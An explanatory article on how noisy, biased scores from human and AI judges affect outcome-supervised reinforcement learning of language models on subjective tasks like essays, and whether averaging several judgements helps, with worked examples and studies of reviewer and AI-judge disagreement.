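# Noisy outcome judgements in subjective tasks, and whether combining several of them helps

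## What is outcome supervision, and what changes when no test can settle success?

Outcome supervision trains an AI model using feedback only on its finished outputs, usually a single score for each. It is mostly used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes the higher-rewarded ones more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned to predict text from a huge amount of writing. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and they call each complete output it produces for a prompt a rollout.

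The alternative is process supervision, which gives feedback on the intermediate steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) worked with maths problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A program could compare each final answer with a key, so outcome feedback needed no people, but process feedback required human labellers to mark each step of every solution as positive, negative or neutral. The research organisation Ought, in its essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, treats the two as ends of a spectrum and expects most real systems to fall between them.

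Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts two prompts. One asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a line of code can check the response against 77. The other asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, and scoring the response means judging its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls the first kind of task verifiable, because a definitive ground truth exists, and the second non-verifiable, because the criteria are subjective. A verifiable task can still have many right answers, as when many different programs pass the same set of tests.

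Grading with an answer key also produces mistakes. Lightman and colleagues point out that a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning gets full marks. But grading the same solution against the key again gives the same mark. An essay's mark can change on a second reading or with a different reader, and there is no key to show which mark was right.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete metric and process feedback for the rest. By that rule, essays are poor candidates for outcome supervision. Developers use it on them anyway. One plausible reason is that process feedback, as the paper notes, requires more human understanding of the task, whereas a reader can rate a finished essay without understanding how good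 essays are written.

### The training loop, with eight essays

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, introduced a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many later projects on non-verifiable tasks have adopted. With outcome supervision, one round goes like this:

1. Take a prompt from the training set.
2. Let the current policy produce a group of rollouts for it, with enough randomness that they differ.
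3. Score each rollout.
4. Convert each score into a group-relative advantage, which measures how far the rollout sits above or below its own group.
5. Adjust the policy so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Then start again with the adjusted policy.

For a rollout with reward $r_i$ in a group with rewards $\mathbf{r}$, the advantage is

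$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

Suppose the prompt asks for a short essay on whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. The policy writes eight essays, A to H, and a judge (any person or AI model that scores or compares outputs) gives each a whole number from 0 to 9. These eight essays are the running example from here on. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a similar set-up in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, training policies with eight rollouts per prompt and an AI judge that scored from 0 to 9.

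| Essay | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +2 | +1.0 |
| B | 4 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C | 8 | +3 | +1.5 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2 | −3 | −1.5 |
| F | 7 | +2 | +1.0 |
| G | 3 | −2 | −1.0 |
| H | 4 | −1 | −0.5 |

The scores add up to 40, so the mean is 5. The squared distances from the mean add up to 32, an average of 4 per essay, so the standard deviation is the square root of 4, which is 2. Dividing the third column by 2 gives the fourth.

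The update then applies an essay's advantage to every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word) in that essay. Essay C's clumsiest sentence gets the same +1.5 as its best one, and the update makes a good paragraph in essay E less likely along with the rest of E. In the process-supervised version in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage depends on the scores of the steps that end at or after it, so different parts of one output can get different advantages.

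The advantages are relative, so noise in one score changes all of them. If the judge had given D a 7, D's advantage would have risen from zero to about +0.8 and C's would have fallen to +1.3, even though C's text was the same. A group in which every score is the same provides no signal, because every advantage is zero. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) describes this as a particular problem near the top of the scale, where many satisfactory responses get the maximum score despite real differences between them. Liu and colleagues wanted finer distinctions than whole numbers allow, so they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 yields a reward of 7.4.

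### Why AI judges do most of the scoring

The scores could in principle come from people, and originally they did, though indirectly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons of short video clips. They called using human feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive", because the learner needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they fitted a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two clips a person would prefer, and used it to generate the rewards. They expected human judgements to be noisy, so the fitting procedure assumed a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random.

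Relying on human scores is even less practical when training language models. The policy training that Liu and colleagues describe ran for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, which comes to at least 1.2 million scores. It took about 120 hours, so the judge had to deliver nearly three scores a second for five days, a pace no panel of essay readers keeps. Human labels also cost more. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost $0.06 from an AI model and $0.67 from a person, though the estimate left out the cost of training annotators and of setting up the AI labelling.

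A reward model still needs many human labels to learn from, and some labs have now moved away from that too. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek no longer trains conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks. Instead, the policy itself scores outputs against written criteria, and the lab trains its judging alongside its writing with only a small set of human annotations. Lambert observes, however, that human data has not been completely replaced and that companies often see it as a substantial advantage over competitors.

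An AI judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring can use as much computing power as the policy does. Liu and colleagues used four eight-chip machines to train the policy and another four to run the judge. In a setup like that, having the judge read every essay twice adds substantially to the computing power needed.

The written criteria usually take the form of a rubric, a list of weighted criteria against which a judge scores an output. In the version of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each criterion $c_j$ gets a 1 if the output meets it and a 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted average

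$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

They gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. A rubric for the essay on driving charges might have three criteria: the essay takes a clear position (essential), answers the best objection (important), and uses a real city as an example (optional). If the judge decides that essay D meets the first and third but not the second, D scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. An answer key is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

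The rubric narrows what the judge has to decide, but it still leaves room for judgement. If the judge changes its verdict on whether essay D answered the best objection, the reward moves from 0.65 to 1. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt about museum exhibits in which one "hard rule" requires exactly five artifacts, which can be checked by counting, while another requires a sense of intrigue and mystery, which is a matter of opinion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes that a rubric's phrasing and format can also affect the scores.

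### Bias and variance

Scores can go wrong in two ways, and the difference decides what averaging can do. Suppose for the moment that essay D deserves exactly 5. (Whether such a number exists is a real question, but the example needs one.) Two judges each read D five times:

- Judge 1 gives 3, 6, 5, 7 and 4.
- Judge 2 gives 7, 7, 6, 7 and 8.

Judge 1's scores vary widely around a mean of 5, while judge 2's stay closer to a mean of 7. Variance, the average squared distance of a judge's scores from their own mean, is 2 for judge 1 and 0.4 for judge 2. Bias, the difference between that mean and the true value of 5, is 0 for judge 1 and +2 for judge 2. The average squared error of a single score is the squared bias plus the variance, which gives 2 for judge 1 and 4.4 for judge 2. Someone who compared only the judges' consistency would therefore choose judge 2, which is less accurate here.

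Averaging the five readings gives 5 for judge 1 and 7 for judge 2. Five hundred more readings would leave judge 2's average at about 7.

Not all bias does damage in GRPO, though. If judge 2 adds two points to each of the eight essays, subtracting the group mean removes them. An error that affects only some essays, such as two extra points for long ones, remains after the subtraction. It also recurs on later prompts, so the policy can learn to write long essays.

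Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". If that is right, averaging an AI judge's repeated judgements would do little to fix its errors, because averaging mostly removes noise and most of the error is bias. This is only a rule of thumb, however, and "noise" can mean several things. A judge may be very consistent when it sees the same request twice and much less so when someone rewords the request.

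### Weak ensembling

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of predictors whose outputs are combined into one. Here, weak ensembling means combining a few imperfect judgements by a simple rule, such as a mean, a median or a majority vote, without modelling in detail how reliable each judge is. The term is not an established one, and the practice has various names in the literature. It takes three forms that are easy to confuse.

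The easiest method to set up is to call one judge repeatedly with the same request. An AI judge's output usually varies randomly, so the same essay can get a 5 on one call and a 6 on the next. DeepSeek used this method with an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged open-ended answers by a vote over repeated calls (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Using six votes instead of one raised its average score on RewardBench, a test of how often a judge picks the better of two responses, from 87.0 to 89.6.

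Another option is to keep the same judge and vary the prompt, either by asking about an essay's argument in one call and its prose in another, or by rewording the instructions. Shan and Shao classify Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, as "principle ensembling". As Lambert describes it, a model compares two responses using a principle drawn at random from a written list. This spreads the principles across the dataset, which differs slightly from scoring each essay under several principles and averaging the scores.

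The most expensive form uses several different judges. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) had multiple frontier models score each response against the same rubric and kept the median for every criterion, to reduce the noise from any single model. It then trained one smaller judge on these medians and used that judge, instead of the panel, to score responses during the policy's training. This is sensible because the panel has to be paid for only once.

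Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models, each trained on a random resample of the same human comparisons. Because the comparisons came from the same people, any prejudice common among those raters would have passed into every model.

Each form of combination reduces a different part of the error. Suppose the judge gave essay F its 7 partly because F is long. Calling the same judge again and averaging the scores reduces the random variation between calls but leaves the bias toward length. Rewording the request might weaken that bias if the original wording encouraged it. Adding other models helps to the extent that they don't share the bias.

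## Is there a single right score to estimate?

Bias was easy to define for essay D because the example gave it a true score of 5. Real essays aren't labelled with a true score. Sometimes one exists but nobody can see it yet, and sometimes it is roughly what experts would agree on. In other cases there is no true score, so averaging more judgements brings the result closer to something else.

One essay on driving charges can contain all of these:

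- It predicts that a charge will cut traffic in the centre by a fifth within ten years. This will turn out true or false, but long after the training run has ended.
- It sets out its argument clearly, or fails to. No future event will settle this, but experienced editors would mostly agree.
- It concludes that cleaner air matters more than the cost to commuters who can't avoid the charge. Informed people can hear every argument and still disagree.

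Ought uses tasks like the traffic forecast to argue for process supervision. It describes gathering outcome data for multi-decade forecasts and policy decisions as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". In one of its examples, a system that advises on product launches could learn from the eventual returns, or from a supervisor who decides before the launch whether the plan looks sound. The supervisor's verdict is available sooner, but it is a prediction, and so is any score a judge gives a ten-year forecast today. Because forecasts eventually have outcomes, a developer can test the judge on old ones whose results have come in, provided the judge doesn't already know those results, which is hard to ensure with a language model.

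Creative writing has no eventual returns against which to check a judgement of quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) instead used the verdicts of another AI model, GPT-5.2, to test whether a model could pick out the best of its own stories. People were also asked to judge, and they preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Both choices are reasonable, but each uses somebody's judgement in place of the missing answer.

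### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Researchers can measure how much judges differ whether or not a true score exists. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein set out a way to do it in their book *Noise* (2021), which *Precision in the Face of Noise* applies to cancer radiotherapy. They start from the usual split between bias and variance, call the variance squared noise, and then divide it:

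$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

System noise is the total disagreement among judges about the same cases. Part of it is level noise, which arises because some judges are more generous than others overall. The rest is pattern noise, which comes from each judge's particular reactions to particular cases. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, the effect of passing circumstances such as tiredness.

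Suppose two more judges, Q and R, score the eight essays alongside the original judge, P.

| Essay | P | Q | R | Essay's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| G | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| H | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge's mean | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The three scores for essay D have an average squared distance of 6 from their mean. For C, where all the judges agree, it is 0. The average over all eight essays is 2, which is the squared system noise. The judges' means of 5, 6 and 4 have a variance of 2/3, which is the squared level noise. Subtracting this from 2 leaves 4/3 for the squared pattern noise. Essay D shows how pattern noise arises. Q scores one point above the panel on average, so we would expect Q to give D a 6, but Q gave it an 8. R scores one point below the panel on average,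 so we would expect a 4, but R gave it a 2.

To measure occasion noise, the judges have to score the same essays again. If they reread the essays a week later, and each judge's scores for the same essay varied with a variance of 1/3, occasion noise would account for 1/3 of the 4/3 variance and lasting differences in taste for the other 1. For an AI judge, a second reading means sending the same request again, and the variation between the resulting scores is its repeat noise.

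When a single judge scores the whole group, subtracting the group mean in GRPO removes level noise, such as judge 2's two extra points, but not pattern noise. D is two points above the group mean in Q's scores and two points below it in R's, so training on Q's scores would make D more likely and training on R's would make it less likely.

None of this arithmetic used a true score, but bias can't be calculated without one. If D really deserves an 8, then Q is right and the panel's average is three points too low, though the table could not show this.

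The line between noise and bias also depends on who does the judging. If R scores every rollout in a training run, R's dislike of essays like D recurs on every similar prompt. The policy can learn to stop writing such essays, so R's taste acts as a bias for that policy. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of panels and committees, accordingly counts a judge's lasting tendencies as bias and uses "noise" only for variation from one occasion to the next.

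### How far do qualified people agree?

In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), written by that year's programme chairs, reports on the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%). Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted.

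*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Again, the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (50.6%). Agreement was lowest on the top papers. One set of committees picked 29 papers for talks or other special prominence and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

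Cortes and Lawrence also fitted a model that splits each review score into a part common to all the paper's reviewers, an offset for the individual reviewer, and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively. In the terms of *Noise*, the offset is level noise and the particular opinion is pattern noise, including occasion noise. Pattern noise contributed about five times as much variance as level noise, and less than half of the variance in scores came from the part the reviewers shared. For staff appraisals the share may be even lower. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to actual performance.

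Under this model, once the offsets are removed, two single reviewers' scores should correlate at about 0.50, and averages of three reviewers each at about 0.75. The measured correlation between the two committees' averages was 0.55. Arbuzov used a different estimate of a single reviewer's reliability and found a smaller shortfall, with a predicted correlation of 0.61 to 0.67 for panels of three or four and a measured one of 0.55 to 0.59 at the two conferences. It is not clear why the measured correlations are lower than predicted. Reviewers who had discussed a paper may have moved toward each other, which would make them look more alike than independent readers are.

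Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree completely if both chose papers by counting references, so even perfect agreement would not show that the committees were right. Seven years after the conference, they compared the papers' review scores with their citation counts. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. Citations are a flawed measure of influence, and looking only at accepted papers, whose scores were mostly high, would weaken any correlation. Still, more reviewers per paper would have made the scores more repeatable, but not necessarily better at predicting influence.

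Professionals judging practical work do not agree much better. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on work from 44 occupations, had experts compare finished work on 220 assignments without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. A comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers coded a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5, then defined the agreement between two graders as

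$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so one vote for the model and one tie count as half an agreement. The average was 70.8%, and two people tossing coins would reach 50%. An automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. That is discouraging for training, where a judge has to separate rollouts from the same policy that may be close in quality.

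People also disagree when the question is narrow. In HealthBench, another test from OpenAI, physicians decide whether a model's answer to a health question meets a single written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, usually two to a case, and found splits on 22.5% of cases. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, and random verdicts at that rate would split on about 35%. Relative to chance, the physicians agreed about as much as the NeurIPS committees, which judged whole papers.

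Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in verdicts to differences in physicians' leniency and 15.8% to the criterion. They treat the remaining 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise, but this overstates the noise because the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad answers. The split rate, the share of cases on which two physicians disagree, gives a better estimate. It is 0.225, and with two physicians per case, the variance within cases is half of that, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for roughly 60% of it.

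Nobody knows how much of that is occasion noise, since no physician judged the same case twice. It could be a lot. In a pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline diagnosis, agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

Some of the disagreement came from unclear requests. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the request was ambiguous or left out information they needed, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the uncertainty was in the medicine itself, the rate was almost the same, at 13.4%. Physicians can apparently agree on whether an answer is good even when the right treatment is in doubt, perhaps because they agree that a good answer should mention the doubt. However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

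All of these studies used a few judgements per case, but Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 short reasoning questions in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Most of the questions in this dataset, ChaosNLI, give a context and a statement and ask whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For these, the researchers chose questions on which five earlier annotators had split three to two. The new majority differed from the old one on 25.0% of the questions from one source and 31.8% from another.

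In two of the examples, five judgements could not distinguish a near-consensus from an even split. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators called it definitely correct, but only 7 of the later 100 did, while 93 chose "neither". In the other, a person glides through the air under a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The first five annotators again favoured "correct" by three to two, but the later 100 split 50 to 50. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the even split, because Nie and colleagues tested annotators on questions with clear answers and blocked those who did badly.

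### Noise to remove, or information to keep?

*Noise* defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be identical. Much of the debate about human disagreement is over whether the judgements ought to be identical. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that the usual effort to minimise disagreement assumes a ground truth, and so overlooks real differences of opinion and questions with several plausible answers. Plank calls this kind of disagreement human label variation. On that view, people reading the parachute question in two ways is a valid result. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to language models by measuring how closely a model's probabilities match the distribution of the 100 labels.

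Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, apply Kahneman's categories to the same kind of data. They found that noise in the labels could shift estimates of human performance by almost 10 percent and of ChatGPT's by more than 4 percent. Both sides doubt the practice of assuming one correct label per question, but they disagree about whether the variation among labels is error.

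Some of the disagreement between reviewers is probably error, and some probably isn't. After the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers what had happened with the 203 papers on which the two committees disagreed, and got answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee, and in 7% the reviewer conceded that the other committee had been right. In some cases, one committee had missed a faulty proof that the other had found, an error that another careful reader would help to correct. In others, experts disagreed about how much a contribution was worth, and another reader would only have added an opinion.

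Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a process is going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to vary, because a consistent mistake shuts out the same kind of paper every time. Consistent mistakes are also a concern when training a policy, because it can learn them far more easily than random ones.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose keeping the disagreement in the reward. They replace the single reward function with several, each carrying a weight, and ask that the set be pairwise calibrated: for any two responses, the weighted share of functions that prefer one should match the share of people who do. If 70% of readers prefer essay A to essay F, functions holding 70% of the weight should score A higher. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $p^*$ be the share of people who prefer $y_1$ and $\hat{p}$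 the weighted share of functions. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat{p}(x,y_1,y_2) - p^*(x,y_1,y_2)\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon$$

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of functions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough, however many people there are. Each function is then used to train a separate policy. A finished system can show the user several answers, pick the policy that fits a stated preference, or choose a policy at random according to the policies' weights.

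The method does not recover the actual groups in the population. Suppose readers split 50–50 on every pair among three essays. Two equal camps with opposite rankings would produce that split, and so would six equal groups, one for each possible ranking. The method can also preserve mistakes. A calibrated set would give 7% of its weight to the view that someone wearing headphones must be listening to music. Halpern and colleagues show that one can drop functions that disagree sharply with the population with a limited loss of calibration, but such disagreement could come from careless readers or from a small minority with a considered view.

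### What a panel's average estimates

Suppose ten readers score essay F, which argues forcefully for the charge. Five live beside the main road and give it a 9, and five drive to work and give it a 1. The mean is 5, four points from every reader's score. Essay H gets a 5 from all ten, so the two essays have the same mean.

Suppose the policy can also write a blander essay that all ten readers score at 6. Training on the mean favours it over F. That may be the right choice if the city has to send one essay to every household, but it is the wrong one if each reader asks for their own essay, because the residents and the drivers could each have had a 9. Taking the median doesn't solve this. With six residents and four drivers, F's median is 9, and the drivers' objections have no effect on the reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar result of ordinary training on one reward, which they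 call preference collapse, where the majority's view grows stronger and the responses become less varied.

The effect of adding judges therefore differs between parts of the essay on driving charges. For the traffic forecast, the panel's average estimates what judges of that kind expect to happen. Adding judges brings that average closer to the truth only to the extent that their errors differ, and the traffic count in ten years' time will show how far off it was.

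When experts score the clarity of an argument, their average estimates the average score that a much larger panel of similar experts would give. The larger panel's average is the closest thing to a true score in this task, and this is the strongest case for averaging. The developer still has to decide who counts as an expert.

When judges weigh cleaner air against cheaper commuting, their average score estimates the mean preference of whoever is on the panel. Adding judges makes that estimate more precise if the mix of judges stays the same, but a different mix would change it. With AI judges, the mix of models may not resemble any human audience. Five models might all give a 6 to an essay that half its readers would score 9 and the other half 1, and their agreement would make the score look reliable.

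## How much do AI judges' scores vary, and why?

An AI judge's score for essay D can change when someone asks again, shows the essays in a different order, rewords the request, changes the scoring scale or switches to another model. Developers often set the judge's temperature to zero to get stable scores. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. This removes much of the variation between repeated calls, but usually not all of it, and it doesn't remove the effects of order, wording, scale or choice of judge.

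### Asking the same judge fifty times

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often a judge contradicts itself. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged two fixed answers to each of 29 tasks in ten categories. Each model compared every pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, all at a temperature of 1.

For the comparisons, the main measure is the flip rate, the share of repeats that differ from the judge's most common verdict:

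$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

If a judge prefers essay A to essay F in 43 of 50 repeats and F to A in the other 7, the flip rate is 14%. The mean flip rate across tasks and judges was 13.6%, but few tasks were close to it. The rate averaged 2.9% on 14 of the 29 tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks (28%). The highest rate was 56%, which is possible only because a tie counts as a third outcome.

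The flip rate is lower than the chance that two runs disagree. If 50 runs split 43–7, two runs picked at random give different verdicts about a quarter of the time.

For the scores, Yagubyan used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeats}}}$$

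Repeat noise, the variation in a judge's scores when it grades the same answer again, made up 42% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. It had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which gives a single score a margin of error of about ±1.2. The average gap between the scores of the two answers to a task was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

These correlations depend on the answers as well as the judge. The answers here averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little real spread and noise made up a larger share of the variance. The scores of the eight essays on driving charges have a variance of 4. If all of that variance reflected real differences, the same repeat noise (a variance of 0.36) would give an intraclass correlation of 4/4.36, or 0.92.

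That helps to explain why exam graders look much steadier. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), one model graded 435 geometry exams four times against 28 yes-or-no criteria, and the intraclass correlation was 0.99. Students' exams differ a lot, and a yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for judgement than an overall impression. Scores can still change often when the correlation is high. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), a GPT judge had an intraclass correlation of 0.94 but gave the same score in only 36% of comparisons between runs. The changes were small, averaging 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

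Yagubyan also asked how many repeats it takes to settle a comparison, and checked how often the majority of a random subset of the repeats matched the majority of all 50. A single repeat matched the full majority 86.6% of the time.

| Tasks | Repeats for a 90% match | Repeats for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

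Close cases need many repeats because the judge has only a slight preference. If a judge prefers essay A 55% of the time, the majority of 11 repeats favors A only 63% of the time. Even when the majority matches the judge's usual verdict, that verdict may be wrong.

The exact figures shouldn't be applied to other judges. Both models are small, old by late 2026 and from the same provider, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality. With 29 tasks, the 95% interval for each judge's mean flip rate runs from about 8% to 20%. The order of the answers also varied randomly between repeats, so order, rather than chance, probably caused some of the flips.

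### What temperature zero leaves behind

When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons at temperature zero, the mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One task still had a flip rate of 50%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats to sampling temperature, depending on the judge, and reports that one judge became fully repeatable at temperature zero.

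The remaining variation probably comes from how providers run the models. A server handles many users' requests together, and tiny rounding differences can depend on which requests share a batch. Such a difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. If the judge writes out its reasoning, everything after that token may differ. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) offers this as a hypothesis and does not isolate the cause. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) cites a supporting result in which judges that researchers ran on their own machines showed no variation at temperature zero. A lab that runs its own judge during training may therefore be able to avoid this noise.

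Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero through Google's cloud platform. The figures below show how often two runs disagreed. For Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared a model's answer with a reference answer. For MT-Bench, it scored each answer separately, and two runs disagreed if they differed on which of two models was ahead on a question.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
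|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 14.7% |

The smallest Claude model was by far the most consistent across repeated runs. The newer Sonnet was more consistent than the older one on Arena-Hard but less consistent on MT-Bench, so there is no sign here that repeat noise reliably falls as models improve. The noise also varies between comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on only 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, but on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

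Yorke found far more variation with GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. Repeating the same set-up changed the result (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of 500 prompts. The two models under comparison were closely matched, and each result combined two calls with the answers in opposite orders, so there was more opportunity for change. The judge also wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In set-ups where it gave only a verdict, the result changed on between 2.0% and 7.0% of prompts. Those set-ups also left out some other instructions, but the difference suggests that written reasoning makes repeated judgements vary considerably more.

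*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a smaller check on judges that decide whether an answer meets a criterion. Two runs of a language model called Luna agreed on 71 of 82 judgements (86.6%). A specialised model called Jev gives a probability that the criterion is met. Over five passes through cases from a chemistry dataset, it changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of them. Its average probability for each of those cases was between 0.4 and 0.6.

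Most of these judges are older than the strongest models of late 2026. Because the rates range from 0.13% to over 20%, a developer has to measure the rate for the judge it plans to use.

### Order, wording, scale and judge

The order in which a judge sees two essays can change its verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts disagreed. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts disagreed on 7.2% of pairs. When all six answers came from the same model, they disagreed on 25.0%, and Gemini was the most consistent of the 13 judges. GPT-5-Chat's rate rose from 14.3% to 43.6%. Some of this disagreement is random variation between runs, because the judges ran at their default temperatures.

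The same-model figures are the relevant ones for training, where all the rollouts in a group come from one policy. Graduate students didn't do much better, with a failure rate of 33.2% on the same-model answers, but different students judged the two orders, so that figure includes differences of opinion. Averaging the two orders corrects for a constant preference for one position but takes twice as many judgements, while scoring each essay on its own avoids that preference.

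The effect of wording is harder to isolate. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning as the first and tried both on ten tasks, with 20 repeats each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and task. Some of these may have been near-even splits that would have changed if the same prompt had been run again.

Yorke measured that baseline by rerunning the judge with the old and new criteria, which changed about 20% of results on average. Switching to the new criteria, which put accuracy first, changed 26.9%. The switch accounted for only 6.7 percentage points of that, even though it changed what the judge was supposed to value. Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a much larger effect, 28.2 points above the baseline, mainly because the judge called far more ties.

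Wording can also make a judge more lenient or more severe. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models and found that detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points when the models judged whether answers were correct, though accuracy rarely changed much. In a separate task of rating the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing the scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points.

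A judge may also favour a different answer when it scores two answers separately than when it compares them directly. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's separate scores implied the same result as its direct comparison on 77.7% of the varied pairs but only 41.5% of the same-model pairs. Tied scores probably explain part of this, because a judge that rounds to whole numbers can give two answers the same score even when a small difference between them would decide a direct comparison.

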